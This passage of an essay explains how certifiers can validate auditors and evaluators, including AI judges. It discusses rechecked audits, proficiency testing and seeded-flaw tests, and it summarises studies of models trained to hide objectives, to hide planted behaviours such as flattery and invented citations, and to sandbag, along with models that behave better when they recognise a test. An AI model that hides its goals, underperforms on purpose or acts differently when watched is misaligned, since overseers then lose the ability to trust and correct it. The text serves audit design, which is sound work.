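A follow-up study also needs to include people who failed, but a compulsory licence keeps them from practising. People who fail to get a voluntary certificate can still practise, so their work can be studied. Margolis and colleagues report that American specialists in internal medicine who hold their board's certificate are five times less likely to face disciplinary action than those who don't, and that heart attack patients treated by certified doctors had 19% lower mortality. But doctors who choose to get certified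 may be more careful to begin with, and one of the paper's three authors works for the board that sells the certificate.

A change in the rules can provide a fairer comparison. Margolis and colleagues cite two studies comparing doctors who had to keep renewing their certificates with very similar doctors who did not. Care from those who had to renew cost the public insurer $167 less per patient per year, with no loss of quality. Self-selection can't easily explain this, because the rule decided who had to renew. The result is evidence about the combined effect of studying, paperwork and testing, so it doesn't show whether exam scores track skill.

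The most informative way to test a qualification is to admit some candidates who failed it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent about 1,000 men to pilot training regardless of their scores on the selection tests. The psychologist Robert Thorndike reported in 1949 that the combined test score correlated 0.64 with success in training. Among the 136 men who would have qualified under later standards, the correlation was 0.18, because their scores covered a narrower range.

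A certifier can test an exam without admitting everyone who takes it. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, 200 pass and 800 fail, and about 78% of those who pass and 43% of those who fail are competent. Suppose she picks 40 of the 800 at random, gives them supervised work and checks it as carefully as the work of those who passed. She should find that about 17 of them are competent. The difference between the groups would be 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16, which is enough to show that candidates who pass are more likely to be competent. She could also estimate that she is turning away between 220 and 470 competent people.

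A certifier who tests an exam by admitting some candidates who failed it might prefer to admit only those who failed narrowly, since they are less likely to do harm. But they are almost as good as candidates who narrowly pass, so the exam would look useless. Comparing these two groups mainly helps her decide whether to lower the cut score. The test would show little about trustworthiness, whatever scores the admitted candidates had, because a dishonest evaluator can behave well under supervision.

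### Rechecking a sample of verdicts

A certifier can also check verdicts directly, as the second team did with pollution readings in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a body overseeing auditors could have a separate auditor, with equivalent access, repeat an audit. It also proposes measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If the certifier chooses which audits to repeat at random and doesn't announce the choice beforehand, the first auditor can't save her best work for those audits.

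When the two auditors disagree, the certifier still doesn't know which is wrong, and when they agree, they may share a mistake. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that search engine researchers have kept their evaluations ahead of their systems by giving the evaluations far more resources, including days of human work to judge what a search engine does in under a second. Likewise, a certifier should give the second auditor more time or deeper access than the first had.

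The overlap between two auditors' findings also gives a rough idea of what both missed. If they find n₁ and n₂ faults, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

The overlap between two auditors' lists of faults can be used to estimate the total number of faults, including those both auditors missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one auditor finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). By that estimate, the first auditor found two thirds of the faults, and five are on neither list. The formula assumes that the auditors work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both will find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

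### Identical samples with known values

Medical and chemical laboratories have to show regularly that their measurements are right. In *proficiency testing*, an organiser sends many laboratories identical samples with a known value. A common score is

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the known value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory and one beyond 3 in either direction is not. If the true value is 50 and σ is 2, a laboratory that reports 55 has a z of 2.5, which is questionable.

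A certifier could measure, over many thousands of runs, how often an AI model follows a certain kind of harmful request, then send that model to several evaluators. Since everyone gets the same model, differences in the results come from the evaluators. This tests whether they can measure a problem they have been told to look for, but not whether they would have thought to look for it.

Laboratories may also take more care with samples that they know are tests, just as some AI models seem to behave better when they recognise a test. American rules therefore require medical laboratories to treat test samples like patients' samples. In a study published in 1985, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control sent prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories through drug treatment clinics, as if they came from patients. Many of the laboratories missed a large share of the drugs.

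A certifier can easily slip known cases into the ordinary work of a rater or an AI judge, but disguising a whole audit is harder. She would need a developer's help to hand over a model with a planted fault during a real audit, and the developer could warn an auditor it liked. She should therefore choose the fault herself and tell as few of the developer's staff as possible.

### Hiding flaws for AI auditors to find

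A *seeded-flaw test* checks whether an evaluator can find a planted fault. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to hide this aim. Four teams that knew nothing about the aim had three days to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

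This suggests that access matters a great deal, but if access made no difference and one team failed by chance, that team would still be the one with the least access a quarter of the time. The test is also hard to repeat with the same people, because they already know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made such tests repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. They ran the test 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

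The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts. The way the examiner hid the faults mattered about as much as the choice of tool, so an auditor's score depends heavily on it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

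A tool can also make some faults easier to find and others harder. When the agent could read transcripts from the automated auditing tool Petri, it found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60, partly because it spent its time on ideas from the transcripts. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool picked up signals about the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. A certifier should therefore test an auditor together with the tools it will use, and check the results for each kind of fault.

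AuditBench was built to compare tools, and a certifier who used it as an exam would have to change two things. The list of behaviours is public, so an agent that knew it could name 10 of the 14 at random and be right 71% of the time without examining any model, which is better than the best tool did. An exam also needs models without planted faults, because if every model has a fault, an auditor who always reports something will never miss one.

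False alarms can be a serious problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a human team five models, two that concealed their abilities and three clean ones. The team at first flagged all three clean models and classified only one of the five correctly. After it was allowed to use more methods, it classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and so few models can't establish a detection rate.

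### Planted faults and natural ones

Nobody has shown that auditors who find planted faults in AI models also find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults are easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a fault that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out. Their agent is a small model, and stronger ones may do better on both kinds of fault.

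Software engineers have studied the same question in ordinary programs. In 2014, Just and colleagues examined 357 real faults in five programs and found that tests which caught small planted errors also tended to catch real ones. About 73% of the real faults resembled a common type of planted error closely enough for this to work. But in 2018, Papadakis and colleagues found that the correlation was weak among test sets of the same size. Larger sets had caught more of both the planted errors and the real faults. Similarly, an auditor who does well on seeded flaws may just have spent more hours on them.

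How common the faults are also matters. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Human reviewers who find nearly every fault in a test where faults are common may miss far more in real work, where most cases are fine.

One advantage of planted faults is that the examiner can control their size. Thomas and colleagues describe deliberately making a search engine worse, for example by adding irrelevant pages or removing its spelling correction, to see whether an evaluation detects the change and how large the change has to be. They consider this most reliable when everyone agrees on what counts as worse. It would work well for wrong doses in medical advice, and less well for tone.

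Thomas and colleagues also mention a collection of past experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing that experts had reviewed and labelled good or bad. Some had bugs that had harmed users. A certifier could build a similar collection from models whose faults came to light only after release. This would be closer to real work, although auditors may have read about the famous cases, and faults already found are probably easier to detect than those still hidden.

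The best check is for a certifier to give, say, 20 auditors a test seeded with faults, have second teams recheck their real audits, and see whether the auditors who found more planted faults also found a larger share of the natural ones. Until someone does this, a poor result on the test is a good reason to reject an auditor, but a good result is weaker evidence for accepting one.

### How many seeded flaws are enough

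Suppose a reviewer finds all 60 of the flaws that a certifier planted. If her true miss rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

If the reviewer finds every flaw, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of flaws, which is 5% for 60 flaws. If she misses one of the 60, the bound rises to 7.7%. To get a bound of 1%, she would have to find about 300 flaws without a miss.

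A certifier who accepts only perfect results will reject many good reviewers. A reviewer who misses 2% of flaws has only a 30% chance of finding all 60. Retakes help such a reviewer but also let in weaker candidates, as Margolis and colleagues note about exams in general. A reviewer who misses 5% of flaws has about a 5% chance of a perfect result on one attempt, but a 21% chance of at least one perfect result in five attempts, even if every attempt uses new flaws.

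The calculation also assumes that the 60 flaws are independent. If they are five versions each of 12 kinds of flaw, and anyone who can find one version can find them all, the certifier has in effect tested only 12 flaws and the bound is 22%. By the same reasoning, an agent that found every behaviour in AuditBench in every run would have shown only that it misses less than about 19% of such behaviours.

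Planting 60 errors in logs for a reviewer to read takes perhaps a few days. If an organisation spent three days auditing each model, as the teams in Marks and colleagues' study did, 60 models would take 180 working days. Certifiers of organisations will have to accept wider bounds, or test smaller parts of an audit many times.

### Checking a proxy across many settings

All of these designs test whether people with higher scores do better work. A certifier who changes her requirements also needs to know whether a change that raises scores will raise accuracy. In the surrogate paradox, such a change can lower accuracy even though people with higher scores do better work.

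Medical researchers deal with this by comparing many trials. Buyse and colleagues (2000), in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*, estimate two effects in each trial i: the treatment's effect on the substitute outcome, αᵢ, and its effect on the true outcome, βᵢ. In the simplest version, they then ask how well one predicts the other across trials:

$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha_i)\,\operatorname{Var}(\beta_i)}$$

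They separately calculate how strongly the two outcomes are associated in individual patients who received the same treatment. This association can be strong even when R² across trials is low, because a useful sign of risk can be a poor guide to treatment, as in CAST. When Buyse and colleagues had too few trials, they divided them by hospital and treated each hospital as a small trial.

For evaluators, the "treatment" would be a new requirement, such as a training course, and the trials would be different workplaces. In each one, the certifier would randomly assign the course to half of the reviewers, then measure how much it changed their exam scores and how many more faults they found. Here are some invented results:

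| Workplace | Change in exam score | Extra faults found per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 |
| B | +4 | +1 |
| C | +6 | +4 |
| D | +8 | +3 |
| E | +10 | +6 |

R² is 0.80, and on average each extra point on the exam goes with another 0.6 faults found. If the course raises scores by 7 points in a sixth workplace, the best prediction is 3.6 extra faults. But with only five workplaces, the 95% prediction interval runs from about −0.3 to 7.5, so the course might make no difference there. Scores would have to rise by about 7.5 points, a figure called the *surrogate threshold effect*, before the certifier could confidently predict any improvement. The threshold would be higher if she allowed for errors in measuring the ten changes.

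Few certifiers of people will ever have enough workplaces for this. It is much more practical for AI judges, because a developer can make the same change to a judge's instructions on 50 different tasks and measure both benchmark agreement and carefully checked accuracy on each. If the gains in agreement don't predict the gains in accuracy, the developer should stop using agreement to choose instructions. A good result would still apply only to similar changes, so it wouldn't show that agreement is a safe guide when the developer replaces the whole model.

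### When a certificate should expire

Even a well-tested requirement supports a certificate only while the evaluator and the work stay roughly the same. Brundage and colleagues propose *live certification* for AI audits, which certifiers of evaluators could also use. Each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system, and states what would count as a material change. When such a change happens, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed it.

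Deciding what is material is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI. The following triggers seem reasonable for evaluators.

| What has changed | Who needs a retest |
|---|---|
| The version or instructions of an AI judge | That judge |
| The kind of system under review, or the length of its tasks | Everyone certified on the old kind |
| The type of errors that new models make | AI judges and overseers, whose error rates may have shifted |
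| An organisation's key staff or main source of money | That organisation |
| Secrecy, because test cases have leaked | Everyone who took the test after the leak |

Retesting an AI judge takes little more than rerunning it on the old cases, so a developer can do it after every update. Certifiers need a less expensive way than a full exam to tell when people and organisations should requalify. Margolis and colleagues report that several American medical boards now send doctors a few questions every month or two instead of relying only on a big exam. A certifier could similarly send evaluators a few cases with seeded flaws at regular intervals.

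Suppose she adds five flaws to a reviewer's ordinary work each month and orders a full retest if the reviewer misses three or more in three months. A reviewer who misses 5% of flaws has about a 4% chance of triggering a retest in any quarter. If the miss rate has risen to 30%, the chance is 87%. But if it has risen only to 10%, the chance is 18%, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for a year or more.

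*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that continuous auditing needs investment in monitoring, steady maintenance and technical skills that audit teams often lack. It recommends annual reviews of an organisation's structure and automated monitoring of what changes fastest. Brundage and colleagues also match the timing to the rate of change, with annual or half-yearly assessments for things like safety culture and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

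A certificate should have a fixed expiry date as well, because nobody will think of every trigger in advance, and evaluators have little reason to report changes that could invalidate their certificates. The right period depends on the work. A year may be reasonable for someone who checks factual claims in short answers, but too long for someone who reviews the newest agents.

If an evaluator fails a retest, the certifier also has to decide what to do about the verdicts the evaluator has given since it last passed, because nobody knows when its accuracy began to fall. The certifier could have another evaluator recheck a random sample from each month, working backwards until the error rate returns to normal.
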